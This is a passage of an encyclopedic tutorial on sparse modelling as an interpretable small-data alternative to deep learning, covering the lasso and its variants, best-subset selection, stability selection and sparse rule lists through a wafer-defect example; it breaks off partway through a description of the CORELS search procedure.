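# Sparse modelling as an interpretable, small-data alternative to deep learning

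## What sparse modelling is and what is claimed for it

Sparse modelling is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for fitting models that use only a few of the available variables, rules or image patterns. Most of a sparse model's possible parts are missing or exactly zero, so a short list of the remaining parts describes it completely. Sparse modelling fits a small model directly to data, whereas pruning deletes connections from a large neural network. Its advocates, who include statisticians, physicists and vendors of factory inspection systems, offer it as an alternative to deep learning where data are scarce and where people have to understand a decision and answer for it.

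### A factory with many sensors and few defects

Engineers at a plant that makes silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips, might want a model that predicts from sensor readings whether inspectors would find a new wafer defective. The sensors record 300 readings for every wafer, such as temperatures, pressures and gas flows. Inspectors have examined 100 wafers and found 10 defective. Each wafer is a sample, each of the 300 readings is a feature, and the inspectors' verdict is the label.

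The simplest candidate is a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀

Here x₁ is the first reading, w₁ is its weight, and w₀ is a constant. A high score means the wafer is probably defective. A weight of zero removes a reading from the model.

The engineers choose the weights using 70 of the wafers, the training data, and hold back the other 30 as test data. Seventy wafers cannot pin down 301 numbers. Ordinarily, infinitely many sets of weights will reproduce all 70 verdicts exactly, and many of them do it by exploiting coincidences, such as a gas flow that happened to run high on the days when the bad wafers came through. This is overfitting: the model matches its training data and fails on new wafers. The test data exist to expose it. The usual remedy is a penalty, also called regularisation, which is an extra cost that the fitting procedure has to keep low along with the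 error. The lasso, the standard method of sparse regression, penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Writing y for the verdict (1 for defective, 0 for sound), it looks for the weights that minimise

Σ (y − score)² + λ Σ |w|

where the first sum runs over the training wafers and the second over the 300 feature weights. The number λ sets the price of a weight. As λ rises, more of the weights become exactly zero, and perhaps four readings out of 300 stay in the model.

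Accuracy can be misleading when defects are rare. In this plant, a model that labels every wafer sound is right 90% of the time but finds no defects. A better measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random defective wafer a higher score than a random sound one. If the test data contain 3 defective and 27 sound wafers, there are 81 pairs of one defective and one sound wafer. A model that ranks 72 of them correctly has an AUC of 89%, while guessing gives 50%. The 89% is still unreliable because it rests on only three defective wafers. Having so few defects makes the model harder to fit as well as to test.

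A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many, arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple curved function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers and often millions of weights. These networks can capture patterns that no single weighted sum can, above all in images, but training one from scratch usually takes a lot of labelled examples. A pretrained model has already been trained on other data, so the factory can reuse it with few or no new examples.

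A neural network with millions of weights is a black-box model because nobody can follow how it reaches a verdict. (A simple formula is also a black box if its owner keeps it secret.) *Introduction to Sparse Modeling* (Someda, 2019) lists two ways to address the problem. One is post-hoc explanation, in which a second method analyses the black box's output and estimates, for instance, which readings raised the score most. The other is to build a model that people can read in the first place.

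Readable sparse models take several forms. For the wafer plant, sparse regression produces a weighted sum with a handful of non-zero weights. Sparse rule learning produces a short list of if-then rules, or a table of points that an operator could add up on paper. Sparse coding describes each small patch of an image as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, and a patch that can't be described well this way may contain a flaw.

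### From the lasso to factory inspection

*スパースモデリングとデータ駆動科学* (Mototake, Igarashi and colleagues, 2017), a Japanese tutorial, traces sparse modelling back to Masumi Ishikawa's "structural learning with forgetting" of the late 1980s. That was a technique for neural networks, which slightly weakens the contrast with deep learning. The usual starting date, though, is 1996, when two papers with quite different aims appeared.

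The first came from statistics. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso and gave two motives for it. One was that setting some weights to zero can improve predictions, because it makes a model slightly wrong on average but much less sensitive to random variation in its training data. The other was interpretation, since an analyst with many variables often wants to know which few have the strongest effects.

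The second came from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field conjectured that a small number of descriptors out of a large set can represent any natural image. They cut ten photographs of scenery in the American northwest into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and used an algorithm to learn 192 patterns from which it could rebuild each patch, using as few patterns as possible. The learned patterns were small oriented edges and stripes at various scales, much like the stimuli that certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain those cells, but dictionary methods for finding defects descend from the same idea.

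Compressed sensing followed in 2006. It addresses how many measurements are needed to reconstruct a signal, such as an image of m pixels. Donoho, in *Compressed Sensing*, proved that if N coefficients in a known mathematical representation capture most of the image, then on the order of N log m measurements are enough, which can be far fewer than m. The measurements must mix information from the whole image. Of the images consistent with them, the reconstruction picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, the quantity that the lasso penalises. Candes and Tao (2006), in *Near-Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, reached closely related results in parallel. This work provided a theory of the conditions under which much can be learned from little data.

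Japan funded a national research programme on sparse modelling from fiscal year 2013 to 2017, with a budget of 1,022 million yen. As its leader, the University of Tokyo professor Masato Okada, wrote in the project summary *Initiative for High-Dimensional Data-driven Science through Deepening of Sparse Modeling*, the programme was founded on the principle that most of the useful information in high-dimensional observations occupies only a few dimensions. It aimed at scientific discovery in fields from medicine to astronomy, and one team set out to picture a black hole from the incomplete data of linked radio telescopes. The reviewers who approved the programme thought it timely, but some feared it would become just one more data analysis technique, according to the selection findings published by KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants (*平成25年度 新学術領域研究（研究領域提案型）審査結果の所見*, 2013).

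The programme received an A in its final official assessment, meaning that its results were in line with expectations. Okada (2023) quoted this grade in *領域代表の挨拶*, an opening address, along with the assessment's count of 985 participating researchers and more than 1,000 papers and other outputs. The programme had also attracted interest from industry, and people from companies made up over half of those attending its final symposium in March 2018, according to *スパースモデリングと高次元データ駆動科学創成への支援と広報*, Okada's (2018) closing report on its outreach.

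HACARUS, a start-up that opened in Kyoto in January 2014, is the most visible firm selling the method. By September 2019 it had 49 employees and had raised 3.7 million US dollars. Its main inspection product, SPECTRO, inspects images of circuit boards, metal and plastic parts, and food for flaws. Much of the popular case for sparse modelling comes from slides and trade-press articles by Takashi Someda, the firm's chief technology officer. These deserve the same scepticism as any sales literature, but they also state plainly several points that the academic papers omit.

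### The advocates' four claims

The case for sparse modelling consists of four claims: it needs little data, it remains accurate, people can read the model, and they can therefore judge, correct and overrule it. These claims need to be assessed separately because a method could easily satisfy one and fail another.

The lowest figures for how much data sparse modelling needs come from people who sell it. Someda claims in *Sparse modelling with small datasets* that an accurate inspection model can need as few as 50 images. Kenshin Fujiwara, the chief executive of HACARUS, gives a figure of 20 for electric-vehicle parts in an article that the software company SAP published about the firm. The article explains that sparse modelling has less to learn because it starts from built-in assumptions. Researchers agree that it can need less data when only a few of the features matter. In the standard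 favourable case, which Someda's 2019 slides also use as their numerical example, only 20 of 1,000 features matter and 100 samples are available. If the problem really is that sparse, assuming sparsity replaces much of the extra data that would otherwise be needed. Donoho's theorem likewise applies only to signals that a few coefficients describe well.

Image counts also need careful interpretation, because any method will produce a model from 20 images, and the important measure is how often that model errs. An image also contains much more data than a row in a table. Each of Olshausen and Field's photographs measured 512 by 512 pixels, enough for 1,024 non-overlapping patches. The first picture of a black hole, the sellers' favourite illustration, is a poor guide to factory work. Astronomers reconstructed that one image from incomplete measurements, whereas an inspection model has to learn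 from a few parts what a defect looks like in parts it was not trained on.

Fujiwara promises accuracy equivalent to deep learning. Someda (2020), in *Sparse modeling software offers novel approach to machine vision inspection*, reports that SPECTRO beat a neural network on images of solar cells with less than a tenth of the training images. He also grants that deep learning performs well where a factory has enough data and can label them. Tibshirani's claim was narrower than either, since he compared the lasso with other ways of fitting a weighted sum. The broader claim has academic defenders, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a readable model rarely has to give up accuracy on tables of meaningful features. The result depends heavily on which model sparse modelling is compared with. The SAP article describes conventional machine learning as learning everything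 from scratch, but a pretrained model does not do that, so a factory choosing a system today would benefit from seeing a comparison with one.

Researchers and sellers agree most closely about readability. Tibshirani called the lasso's models interpretable because they contain exact zeros, and an engineer at the wafer plant can take in four sensor readings and their weights at a glance, but not 300. Someda makes the same point about inspection, where a small set of key features is supposed to show the user how the software reached its conclusion. But Okada's closing report states that the lasso does not reliably select one combination of explanatory factors, so a slightly different batch of wafers might give the engineer a different short list. With images, there may also be no short list of sensors to read. SPECTRO provides heat maps and anomaly scores, which help users find the suspicious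 spot but don't explain what went wrong there.

The last claim concerns people's part in the decision, and it comes mainly from those selling sparse modelling. Someda's slides list three questions that users cannot answer with a black box: why did I get this result, when does the model succeed or fail, and how can I correct it? The slides imply that users can answer them with a sparse model. For example, an engineer might see a large weight on humidity, remember that the humidity sensor was faulty in March, remove the reading and fit the model again. But people might also read the four weights and miss the faulty sensor, or "correct" a weight that was right. Tibshirani used "interpretable" to describe the model and did not test what readers did with it. Whether people catch the errors of a model they can read is a question about human behaviour, so it has to be settled by experiments with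 people rather than theorems about weights.

Sellers add practical advantages to these four. Someda writes that sparse models train quickly on an ordinary processor and can run on the factory's own machines, so confidential images never leave the site. A firm may value these advantages even if it doesn't need to interpret the model.

Okada's group at the University of Tokyo has pointed out in lecture slides that sparse modelling applies to almost every kind of learning machine, including deep learning, so the two are not strictly rivals. Sellers of sparse modelling contrast small, readable models with large, unreadable ones, and that claim is worth testing.

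### Why factories find the case attractive

A well-run factory produces very few defects, so it may log readings from every machine all day and still have only a handful of examples of the fault it wants to predict. *How to Do Machine Learning with Small Data* (Kraljevski, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a review by researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Dresden and the technical university in Cottbus, lists imbalanced data and rare events among the main difficulties of industrial applications. Most of the logged data also lack labels, and labelling takes skilled people's time.

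Kraljevski and colleagues argue that data from elsewhere often don't help, because sensor readings are specific to the task. The data also don't stay valid for long. They observe that methods built on big data suit stable conditions, while industrial systems often change over time. The manufacturer of a new part has no archive of defective ones. Fujiwara's example of electric-vehicle components is a sales pitch, but the problem is real, because by the time the factory has collected thousands of defective parts, it has also shipped or scrapped them.

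Engineers also want to stop a fault from recurring, and detecting it does not show them how. Someda's 2020 trade-press article appeals to Toyota's Five Whys, the practice of asking "why?" repeatedly until the root cause of a problem is found. Deep learning can detect a defect, he writes, but cannot explain why it is one. He also credits sparse modelling with extracting causes from the data, which claims too much, because a non-zero weight shows only that a reading helps to predict defects. If a worn pump both lowers the chamber pressure and contaminates the wafers, the model may put all its weight on pressure, and an engineer who adjusts the pressure will still get bad wafers. A short list of readings gives the engineer a place to start, but tracing the defect to the pump still takes someone who knows the machine. Kraljevski and colleagues similarly warn, about small data in general, that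 applying machine learning without knowledge of the underlying problem can lead to wrong conclusions.

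## Sparse regression: how a model selects a few variables

Least squares, the classical way to fit a weighted sum, chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. It works well when samples greatly outnumber features, but not at the wafer plant, where many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. For example, suppose a plant has two sensors and data from one wafer, for which both sensors read 1 and the model must produce a score of 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 all give zero error, so least squares cannot determine which to use.

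This makes the weights impossible to interpret. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, points out that when features outnumber samples, at least one feature has a positive weight in one least-squares solution and a negative weight in another. An engineer who asked whether high pressure goes with more defects or fewer could get opposite answers from two equally good fits. Choosing between the solutions requires an extra assumption, and sparse regression assumes that most weights are zero.

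### Searching for the best few features

The most direct way to use that assumption is best-subset selection. The engineers fix a number k and look for the weights that minimise

½ Σ (y − score)², with at most k weights different from zero.

The factor of one half only simplifies later formulas. The problem is difficult because there are so many candidates. There are about 331 million ways to choose four readings out of 300, and about 1.4 billion billion ways to choose ten. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast in every case as the number of features grows. In 2015, the standard software could handle only about 30 features.

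Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, showed that exact search could handle much larger problems. They gave each feature a switch that is either 0 or 1. A switch at 0 forces the feature's weight to zero, and at most k switches can be 1. This makes the task a mixed integer optimisation problem, for which commercial solvers exist. A solver divides the possibilities into branches, such as "reading 12 is in" and "reading 12 is out", and calculates a lower limit on the error within each branch. It can discard a branch if a solution it has already found has an error below that limit. The method found provably best subsets within minutes for problems with thousands of samples and hundreds of features. With 50 or 100 samples and 1,000 or 2,000 features, it found near-optimal subsets in minutes but needed hours to prove how close to optimal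 they were.

### How the lasso sets weights to zero

The lasso replaces the limit on the number of weights with its price λ on their absolute size. With the same half in front of the squared error, its formula becomes

½ Σ (y − score)² + λ Σ |w|

This problem is convex, meaning roughly that the function being minimised is shaped like a single bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get trapped in a poor solution.

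The absolute value produces exact zeros because it has a corner at zero. Suppose a reading's weight is zero and the engineers raise it by a tiny amount. The penalty rises by λ times that amount. If the squared error falls by less than that, the weight is better left at zero. Ridge regression penalizes squared weights instead. The square of a tiny number is negligible, so almost any reading that reduces the error a little gets a small weight. Ridge regression therefore shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

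The penalty depends on the size of each weight, so the features need a common scale. Otherwise, a pressure in pascals would need a much smaller weight than the same pressure in bars, and would be penalised less. Analysts therefore standardise each feature first, for instance by shifting it to an average of zero and scaling it so that its squared values add up to 1.

Coordinate descent then finds the weights by adjusting one at a time:

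1. Set all the weights to zero, or to any other starting values.
2. Take one feature. From each sample's y, subtract the part of the score that the other features currently supply. The remainder is the partial residual, which is what this feature still has to explain.
3. Multiply the feature by the partial residual in each sample and add up the results. The total, z, is the weight that least squares would give this feature on its own.
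4. Move z towards zero by λ. If it would reach or cross zero, set the weight to exactly zero.
5. Go on to the next feature, and cycle through them all until the weights stop changing.

Step 4 is soft thresholding, which sets the new weight to z − λ if z is greater than λ, z + λ if z is less than −λ, and 0 otherwise. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues helped popularize the procedure in *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007), although they admitted that they had not appreciated its value before. On a diabetes dataset with 442 samples and 10 features, the procedure reached the lasso solution after 14 steps.

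In the simplest example, the features are standardised and uncorrelated, so each weight can be computed independently and one pass through the features is enough. Suppose least squares gives four sensors the weights 3.0, −1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and λ is 0.5. Soft thresholding turns 3.0 into 2.5 and −1.2 into −0.7. The other two weights are smaller than 0.5, so both become zero. The support, the set of features with non-zero weights, consists of the first two sensors.

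A λ of 0.5 can have different effects in different programs because they scale the problem differently. The widely used package glmnet, for example, divides the total in step 3 by the number of samples before thresholding (*Data-driven configuration tuning of glmnet for balancing accuracy and computational efficiency*, 2026). The method is also fast. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) report in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* that glmnet took under a hundredth of a second on an ordinary laptop to fit 500 samples and 100 features at 100 values of λ.

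The lasso removes most of the ambiguity of least squares. Ryan Tibshirani shows that if the readings vary continuously, the solution is almost certainly unique and has no more non-zero weights than there are samples. With 70 samples, the wafer plant would therefore get a list of at most 70 readings. Features with only a few possible values, such as an on/off valve or a machine number, can make the solution ambiguous again. In one example with 5 samples and 10 features, he ran two algorithms on the same data with the same λ. One kept features 1 to 4, the other kept only 1 to 3, and both solutions were equally good. However, two lasso solutions for the same data and λ can never assign opposite signs to the same feature's weight.

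### Choosing λ

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, notes that analysts often choose λ by cross-validation. They cannot choose it by minimizing the lasso formula on the training data, because a λ of zero always gives the smallest training error. The engineers would divide their 70 training wafers into, say, ten parts of seven. For each candidate λ, they would fit the model to nine parts, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until every part had served once as the test. They would then choose the λ with the lowest average error and refit the model to all 70 wafers.

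The candidate values of λ usually start at the smallest one that removes every feature and decrease from there. In *Transfer Learning via ℓ1 Regularization*, for instance, Takada and Fujisawa (2020) searched down to a ten-thousandth of that value using ten-fold cross-validation. Each solution is a good starting point for fitting the next λ, so the whole series takes little more computation than a few separate fits.

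With few samples, the choice of λ depends heavily on chance. The plant's 70 training wafers include only seven defective ones, so at least three of the ten parts contain no defects. The engineers can use those parts to check a model for false alarms, but not for missed defects. If they shuffled the wafers and divided them again, a different λ might well have the lowest error, and the list of sensors might grow from four to fifteen. They could use five parts and spread the defects evenly, with one or two in each, or repeat the whole procedure with many divisions and average the errors, though they would still have only seven defective wafers. They could also follow the common rule of taking the largest λ whose error lies within one standard error of the lowest, which gives a shorter list but doesn't remove that limit either.

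Cross-validation selects the λ that gives the best predictions, but the engineers may want to know which features matter, and a model can often predict well with irrelevant features included. Bertsimas and colleagues observe that with noisy, correlated data the lasso needs many non-zero weights to predict well, and some of them belong to features that are pure noise. Raising λ removes these features but can also remove relevant ones.

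### The lasso's faults and their repairs

Soft thresholding shrinks every surviving weight by the same amount, so the lasso underestimates strong effects. In the four-sensor example, the first sensor's weight should have been 3.0. The adaptive lasso corrects this by penalizing weights less if they were large in a rough first fit. It replaces λ|w| with λ|w| / |w̃|^γ, where w̃ is the first estimate and γ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. A feature with a large first estimate is barely penalized, while one with a tiny first estimate is penalized so heavily that it usually drops out.

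*Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond* (Takada and Fujisawa, 2023) describes a deeper problem that the adaptive lasso also addresses. If λ is small enough for the ordinary lasso's weights to approach the true ones at the usual best rate, the chance that it keeps exactly the right features stays below 100%, however many samples are collected. A larger λ can fix the selection under further conditions, but the weights then converge more slowly. The adaptive lasso can achieve both correct selection and the best rate, as if the right features were known in advance. But this result assumes that the number of samples grows without limit while the number of features stays fixed. It offers little assurance for a plant with 70 wafers and 300 readings, where least squares can't even give a unique first estimate.

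The relaxed lasso is a simpler method that uses the lasso to choose the features, fits ordinary least squares to those features alone, and then takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights. Best-subset selection avoids the shrinkage altogether, and in experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues it predicted better than the lasso while using fewer features. In those experiments, the variance of the features' contribution was roughly 2 to 10 times that of the noise. Hastie and colleagues, who considered a ratio above 2 rare in many practical applications, repeated and extended the comparison. They found that best subsets did better when the features explained most of the variation in the outcome, and the lasso did better when noise dominated. The relaxed lasso did best overall, coming close to the better of the two methods in each situation.

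The next fault is that when features are correlated, a small change in the data can change which one the model selects. Suppose two thermometers sit side by side in a chamber and their standardised readings have a correlation of 0.9. The first matches the defects slightly better: in step 3 of coordinate descent, its total is 1.00 when the other weight is zero, against 0.94 for the second. With λ at 0.5, the first thermometer gets a weight of 0.5. The second's total then falls to 0.94 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.49, just below λ, so its weight is zero. If a few different wafers had swapped the two initial totals, the second thermometer would have got 0.5 and the first zero. The predictions would hardly change, but an engineer might inspect a different part of the machine.

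Takada and Fujisawa's 2020 paper explains the cause geometrically. When two features are nearly identical, the error depends almost entirely on the sum of their weights, and so does the lasso's penalty if the weights have the same sign. The lasso therefore has little basis for dividing the sum between them. The elastic net adds a second penalty, ½ λ₂ Σ w², which is lower when similar features share the weight. With λ₂ at 1, the thermometers get weights of about 0.19 and 0.13, and swapping the totals swaps these two numbers, so the engineer sees both thermometers either way. However, the elastic net selects more variables and shrinks the weights more.

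The following table shows the methods applied to the four uncorrelated sensors. The adaptive lasso uses γ = 1 and takes the least-squares weights as its first estimate, and the relaxed lasso gives equal weight to its two components.

| Method | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic net, λ = 0.5, λ₂ = 1 | 1.25 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
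| Adaptive lasso, λ = 0.5 | 2.83 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Relaxed lasso, λ = 0.5 | 2.75 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Best subset of two | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The group lasso is a variant for features that belong together. If a wafer can pass through any of five polishing machines, an analyst typically represents the machine with several yes-or-no features. The lasso might keep two of these and drop the rest, which doesn't clearly show whether the choice of machine matters. The group lasso penalizes the square root of the sum of squared weights within each group, so it keeps or drops all of a group's features together.

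The fused lasso suits features with a natural order, such as the temperature in each second of a heating cycle. It adds a penalty on the differences between neighbouring weights, Σ |wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁|, so the weights tend to form blocks of equal value. An engineer would then see one period that matters, such as seconds 40 to 55, instead of scattered seconds. Plain coordinate descent fails here because it changes one weight at a time. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, two neighbouring weights should both be −1.05, but the algorithm stops with both at −0.69 because moving either one alone makes the result worse. They had to add steps that move neighbouring weights together.

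### Missing readings and outdated models

Factory tables also have gaps because sensors fail, transmissions drop out, and inspectors measure only some of the parts. Discarding every wafer with a missing reading could leave hardly any. Toshiba and Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics developed a version of the lasso to handle these gaps, called HMLasso ("lasso with high missing rate").

*HMLasso* (Takada, Fujisawa and Nishikawa, 2018) uses the fact that the lasso doesn't need the full table, only the covariance of each feature with every other feature and with the outcome. The analyst can estimate each covariance from the samples in which both values are present. But estimates from different sets of samples may contradict each other. For instance, they might imply that A rises very closely with B, and B with C, while A falls as C rises. The quantity to minimise can then decrease without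 limit, and the fit breaks down.

An earlier method, CoCoLasso, replaces the covariance estimates with the nearest consistent set but treats them all as equally reliable. An estimate based on three wafers can therefore distort others based on thousands. HMLasso weights each estimate by the share of samples in which both variables were measured, so pairs with little data have less influence.

Toshiba reports that HMLasso reduces the estimation error by 41% compared with CoCoLasso. That figure comes from artificial data with half the values missing on average, according to a press release from the Institute of Statistical Mathematics (2019), which left tests on actual manufacturing tasks for later. The simulations that Takada and colleagues published used between 1,000 and 100,000 samples, which is not small data. For their test on real data, they used 372 housing projects in Tehran and deleted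 some of the values themselves. HMLasso beat the other methods in nearly all cases, most clearly when many values were missing.

The basic estimates also assume that values are missing completely at random, which would be false if inspectors measured suspicious wafers more often than others. The *hmlasso vignette*, a guide to the method's package for the statistical language R, recommends fewer than 200 variables because the implementation is simple, and the wafer plant has 300. CRAN, the main archive of R packages, removed the package in December 2022 over uncorrected issues, according to R Observatory's *hmlasso* page. *Structural Results on the HMLasso* (2025) presents mathematical results that allow faster algorithms to solve the problem.

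Another difficulty is that a plant's model goes out of date. When the engineers replace a pump, they could fit a new model to the few wafers made since then, or pool old and new wafers and mix two different processes. Takada and Fujisawa's 2020 paper offers a compromise called Transfer Lasso. Its penalty is

λ (α Σ |w| + (1 − α) Σ |w − w̃|)

where w̃ is now the weight in the old model and α lies between 0 and 1. The first part pulls weights towards zero, and the second pulls them towards their old values. Both parts have corners, so a weight can be exactly zero or exactly unchanged. For an uncorrelated, standardised feature with λ and α both at 0.5, an old weight of 2.7 survives unaltered if the new data alone suggest anything from 2.7 to 3.2. The engineers then need to review only the weights that moved.

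In simulations with 500 old samples, 50 new ones and 100 features, Takada and Fujisawa varied how many of the relevant features changed between the two sets. Transfer Lasso estimated the weights most accurately in almost every case. Pooling all the data was more accurate when no features had changed, and fitting only the new data was slightly more accurate when most had. They also tested it on 1,500 newsgroup messages, arranged so that a reader's interest switched from space and baseball to medicine. The messages were fitted in batches of 50, and Transfer Lasso nearly always achieved a higher AUC on the next batch than a lasso that used only the latest batch.

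A misleading old model still slows convergence to the right weights. Setting α to 1 removes the old model's influence, but the analyst has to recognise when to do this. Takada and Fujisawa chose α by cross-validation, which is least dependable when there are few new samples.

### Selecting the terms of an equation

The features in a sparse regression can be candidate terms for an equation as well as sensor readings. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses candidate terms. As *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2026) explains, an engineer records how a system changes over time and calculates its rate of change at each moment. She then builds a library of possible terms, such as x, x², xy and sin x, and looks for a few whose weighted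 sum reproduces the rate of change. For a capacitor discharging through a resistor, the method should keep a single term and find that the voltage V falls at a rate of V/RC, where R is the resistance and C the capacitance.

The original SINDy algorithm uses repeated least-squares fits instead of the lasso. It fits all the terms, deletes those whose weights fall below a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no more terms drop out. The surviving weights are therefore not shrunk. *AC-SINDy* (2026) reports that in practice this procedure has done better than lasso-based methods at finding sparse, readable equations.

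SINDy's main weakness is that it needs the rate of change, which engineers rarely measure directly. Calculating the rate from noisy data amplifies rapid fluctuations. For example, a vibration with an amplitude of 0.01 and a frequency of 100 radians per second adds an error with an amplitude of 1 to the rate. Smoothing the data helps, as do versions of SINDy that use integrals instead of rates.

The library also has to suit the problem. Li and colleagues give the example of a pendulum filmed by a camera. The equation of motion has one simple term when written using the pendulum's angle, but it is no longer sparse when written using the horizontal and vertical positions that the tracking software records. For a drone with four propellers, they judge that standard SINDy would not easily find the full equations, so they fix the known physics and use the regression to find only the unknown forces.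 The method saves data partly by relying on what an engineer already knows.

### How far to trust the selected list

With 300 readings, many of them correlated, whole lists can change, just as the two thermometers changed places. The engineers can test this by fitting the lasso to random subsets of their wafers. Humidity might appear in every list and gas flow in only a third of them, an important difference that the single list from the full data would not show. Best-subset selection is no more stable. Hastie and colleagues note that the lasso's fitted values change smoothly as the outcomes change, while those from best-subset selection jump whenever a different subset becomes the best fit.

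Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed in 2010, turns this test into a method. The analyst fits the lasso to perhaps 100 random halves of the data and keeps only the features that appear in more than a set share π of the fits. If each fit selects q of the p features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features in the final list is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) p)

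With 300 readings, ten selected per fit and π at 90%, the limit is about 0.4 false entries. The guarantee assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected, which correlated sensors can easily violate. Ensemble-SINDy, one of the extensions that Li and colleagues describe, similarly refits the model to resampled data and tracks which terms of the equation recur.

A hundred fits take little computing time, but each uses half of the 70 training wafers. That half contains only three or four defects, so a sensor with a real but moderate effect may not be selected often enough. Different fits also tend to select different features from a correlated group. If each of two thermometers appears in half the fits, neither reaches 90%, and the final list omits temperature altogether. One remedy is to combine such sensors into a single feature before fitting.

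Ordinary p-values are no substitute for these checks. A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if the feature had nothing to do with the outcome. The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the feature before looking at the data, but the lasso picks features because they look strong in the same data. Suppose that none of the 300 readings is related to defects, and that the readings are independent of each other. About 15 would still have p-values below 0.05. The smallest p-value would almost always be below 0.05, and half the time it would be below 0.0023. An engineer who selected that reading and then calculated its p-value would seem to have strong evidence of a link to defects, even though the association arose by chance.

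Methods that correct this are called post-selection inference. The simplest splits the data, using one half to choose the features and the other half to calculate the p-values. This is valid, but each half then contains few defects. A more elaborate approach, which Jason Lee and colleagues worked out for the lasso in 2016, uses all the data for both tasks. The lasso selects a particular list of features, with particular signs, exactly when the outcomes satisfy a set of simple inequalities. The analyst can therefore calculate how surprising a weight is among only those datasets that would have produced the same list.

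The standard version of this calculation assumes normally distributed noise and a λ fixed in advance, but the plant has yes-or-no verdicts and would probably choose λ by cross-validation. Extensions cover both cases but require further approximations. The confidence intervals can also be so wide that they rule out very little, especially for a feature that barely made the list. If the plant can wait for another 100 wafers, its engineers can keep the current list and calculate ordinary p-values using only the new data.

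## Sparse rule learning: short rules and points tables

Many faults depend on a combination of conditions. A vacuum pump may run safely for months while hot or while vibrating, but fail soon once it is both. If-then rules express such combinations directly, whereas in a weighted sum an extra degree of temperature changes the score by the same amount whatever the other sensors show. Sparse rule learning keeps the rules few and short.

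### One decision in four forms

Suppose that the engineers at the wafer plant want to inspect vacuum pumps before they fail, and that an algorithm has produced this table from records of past failures:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Vibration above 4 mm/s | 3 |
| Bearing temperature above 80 °C | 2 |
| More than 6,000 hours since the last service | 1 |

This is a scoring system, a short table of conditions that are each worth a whole number of points. An operator adds up the points for the conditions a pump meets. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(5 − total)) converts the total into the chance that the pump will fail within a month, which is 12% for 3 points, 27% for 4, 50% for 5 and 73% for 6. The engineers want to inspect any pump whose risk exceeds 25%, so they set the threshold at 4 points. A pump that vibrates at 5.1 mm/s, runs at 72 °C and had its last service 7,000 hours ago scores 3 +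 0 + 1 = 4, so they inspect it.

A rule list is an ordered series of rules, in which the first rule that applies settles the matter:

1. If vibration is above 4 mm/s and temperature is above 80 °C, inspect.
2. Otherwise, if vibration is above 4 mm/s and the last service was more than 6,000 hours ago, inspect.
3. Otherwise, let the pump run.

A rule set has no order, and the engineers inspect a pump if it meets the conditions of any rule. With a sparse decision tree, they answer one question at a time. They might check vibration first and let the pump run if vibration is low. Otherwise they check the temperature, and they look up the last service only if the pump is cool.

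All four forms give the same decision for every pump, because no pump can reach 4 points without the 3 for vibration. The points table also ranks the pumps, so the engineers can start with those that score 6. A rule list is convenient for exceptions. If it begins with "if the pump is new, let it run", the later rules don't have to exclude new pumps. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, note that every rule list is a decision tree, and that any decision tree can be rewritten as a rule list.

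### The price of a rule

Methods for learning rules generally minimise some version of

error on the training data + λ × number of rules

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), developed by Angelino and colleagues, measures error as the share of training samples that the rule list misclassifies. With a penalty λ of 0.01 per rule, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the samples to be worth adding. Other methods penalise each leaf of a decision tree, or each condition in a rule, since a rule with five conditions is harder to follow than a rule with one.

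A λ that suits thousands of samples can be too small for 70. One wafer is 1.4% of the plant's training data, so at a λ of 0.01, a rule that catches a single defective wafer reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. The best list could then consist of seven rules, each describing one of the seven defective wafers. To prevent this, λ has to be above 1/70. But at 0.1 or more, no list can beat the empty one, which classifies every wafer as sound and is wrong 10% of the time. This error measure also counts a missed defect and a false alarm equally. Angelino and colleagues resampled their training data to balance the two classes when the cases of interest were rare.

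The lasso's penalty changes smoothly as a weight moves away from zero, but the number of rules changes only in whole numbers. An algorithm therefore can't find the best list by following a gradient, and researchers have found several other methods.

### Searching every rule list

CORELS starts from a set of candidate conditions, some of them joined by "and", and searches all the ordered lists that it could build from them. With 46 candidates, there are 91,080 lists of three rules and about 15 million billion lists of ten. Branch and bound, which solvers also use for best-subset selection, makes it possible to discard most of them unexamined:

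1. Start with the empty list, which gives every sample the more common label, and record its objective as the best so far.
2. Take a partial list and add a rule to the end. The samples that meet the new rule's conditions, and no earlier rule's, all get the label that is most common among them.
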